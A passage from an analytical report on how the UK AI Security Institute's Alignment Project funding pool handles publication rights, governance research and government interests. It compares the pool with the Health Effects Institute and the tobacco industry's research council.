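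The public lists of grants can't show that anyone proposed a study of conduct, let alone that a pool refused one. One of the 50 Alignment Project grants that can't be identified might fund such a study.

A study of conduct may also be too urgent to wait for a research grant, as inspections of new models are. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to start within weeks and needed access to confidential records, so an invitation was more useful to them than a call for proposals.

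### Permission to publish

Applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they would need approval to publish. UK AISI answered in August 2025 that any restrictions would be decided "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the type of project and its funder. It expected ordinary grant reporting rules to apply in general, and mentioned commercial or sensitive information as an extra concern for companies that took venture capital. It advised applicants to settle any requirements with the funder before releasing results.

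This is a much weaker promise than HEI's. Applicants couldn't know in advance which member would pay for their project, or whose conditions would apply. UK AISI also said the funding agreement was typically not negotiable, so an applicant who found an unwelcome clause after months of work on a proposal would usually have had to accept it or turn down the funding.

The details may be vague just because the coalition was new and its lawyers hadn't settled them. Most of the identifiable grantees work at universities, which are used to insisting on the right to publish. The Tübingen group already plans to release its benchmarks and methods. There is no public sign that a member has blocked a paper.

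Members have some influence even without a veto on publication. Grantees must report on their milestones to receive each payment, and they typically have monthly calls with a research sponsor. If a project can't be completed, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. These are normal safeguards for public money, and the grantee keeps the intellectual property. But a member would hear early about a study that made it nervous, while the researchers still needed the next payment.

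| Fund | Do the main members want different answers? | Who can stop a finding from appearing? |
|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Yes, a regulator and the industry it regulates | Neither sponsor, since HEI promises to publish |
| Council for Tobacco Research | No, on whether smoking causes disease | Nobody for ordinary grants, at least officially |
| AI Safety Fund | Partly, since foundations belong as well as AI companies | The grant terms aren't public |
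| Alignment Project | Partly, since governments and foundations belong as well as companies | It depends on the funder and the project |

The tobacco council's row shows why a right to publish isn't enough by itself: a fund that never pays for research that could hurt its sponsors will have few damaging findings to suppress. HEI's promise to publish was valuable because its scientists also studied questions that mattered to both sponsors.

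### Research on governance

An applicant also asked whether the Alignment Project would accept work on international relations, governance and policy, or only technical proposals. UK AISI replied that it welcomed non-technical applications that matched the project's priorities and met its criteria.

Governance work was therefore not formally banned, though none of the identifiable grants fund it. A political scientist could have proposed to study, say, how a company's incentives affect the oversight of its most capable models. But the priorities make such a proposal less likely to succeed, because they concern ways to keep AI systems from acting dangerously, and most of the suggested questions are technical.

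Grantees can't spend the project's money on lobbying, whether by an outside firm or by their own staff. This is a reasonable limit on a government grant, and researchers can still recommend a law. But the political work that Alfour wants donors to support would need another source of money.

### What ministers want from alignment

Governments have their own interests in these pools. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

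Research on bias regularly embarrasses AI companies, because anyone with access to a product can test whether it treats groups differently. Bias is also politically divisive. A government that drops the subject avoids quarrels with companies, some voters and possibly other governments. There is no public evidence about which of these considerations mattered, and ministers could reasonably want a small institute to concentrate on catastrophic risks.

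Five months after its remit narrowed, the institute opened the Alignment Project, which put an unusual emphasis on theory. It had moved away from a politically contested topic while taking on topics that are contested among researchers. A funder can easily avoid political disputes without avoiding scientific ones, though critics of pools often treat the two as the same kind of timidity.

On the day it announced the new name, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. In July 2025 it signed a similar agreement with OpenAI, days before the Alignment Project opened. Both companies now contribute to the pool. The government is therefore their potential customer and their partner in funding research, while its institute tests their models. The EPA had a simpler relationship with the car makers, because it dealt with them mainly to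 limit their emissions.

Ministers also have a stake in the findings because they hope alignment will encourage people to use AI. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the pool, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The UK government linked the research to higher productivity, faster medical scans and new jobs. Research that made AI more trustworthy would serve the aim of wider adoption. Ministers would be much less likely to welcome research showing that people already trust AI too much, or that the government had adopted it too quickly, though it would be at least as useful to the public.

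There is some evidence that the institute tolerates awkward facts and critics. It published the account of how its own cyber tests went wrong, including the faults in its supervision. Shlegeris, who said OpenAI had left perhaps the most important part of the July incident out of the investigation, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does a scientist from Google DeepMind. Shlegeris joined the board before the incident, so his appointment doesn't show whether the pool would pay for the rest of the investigation if a researcher asked.
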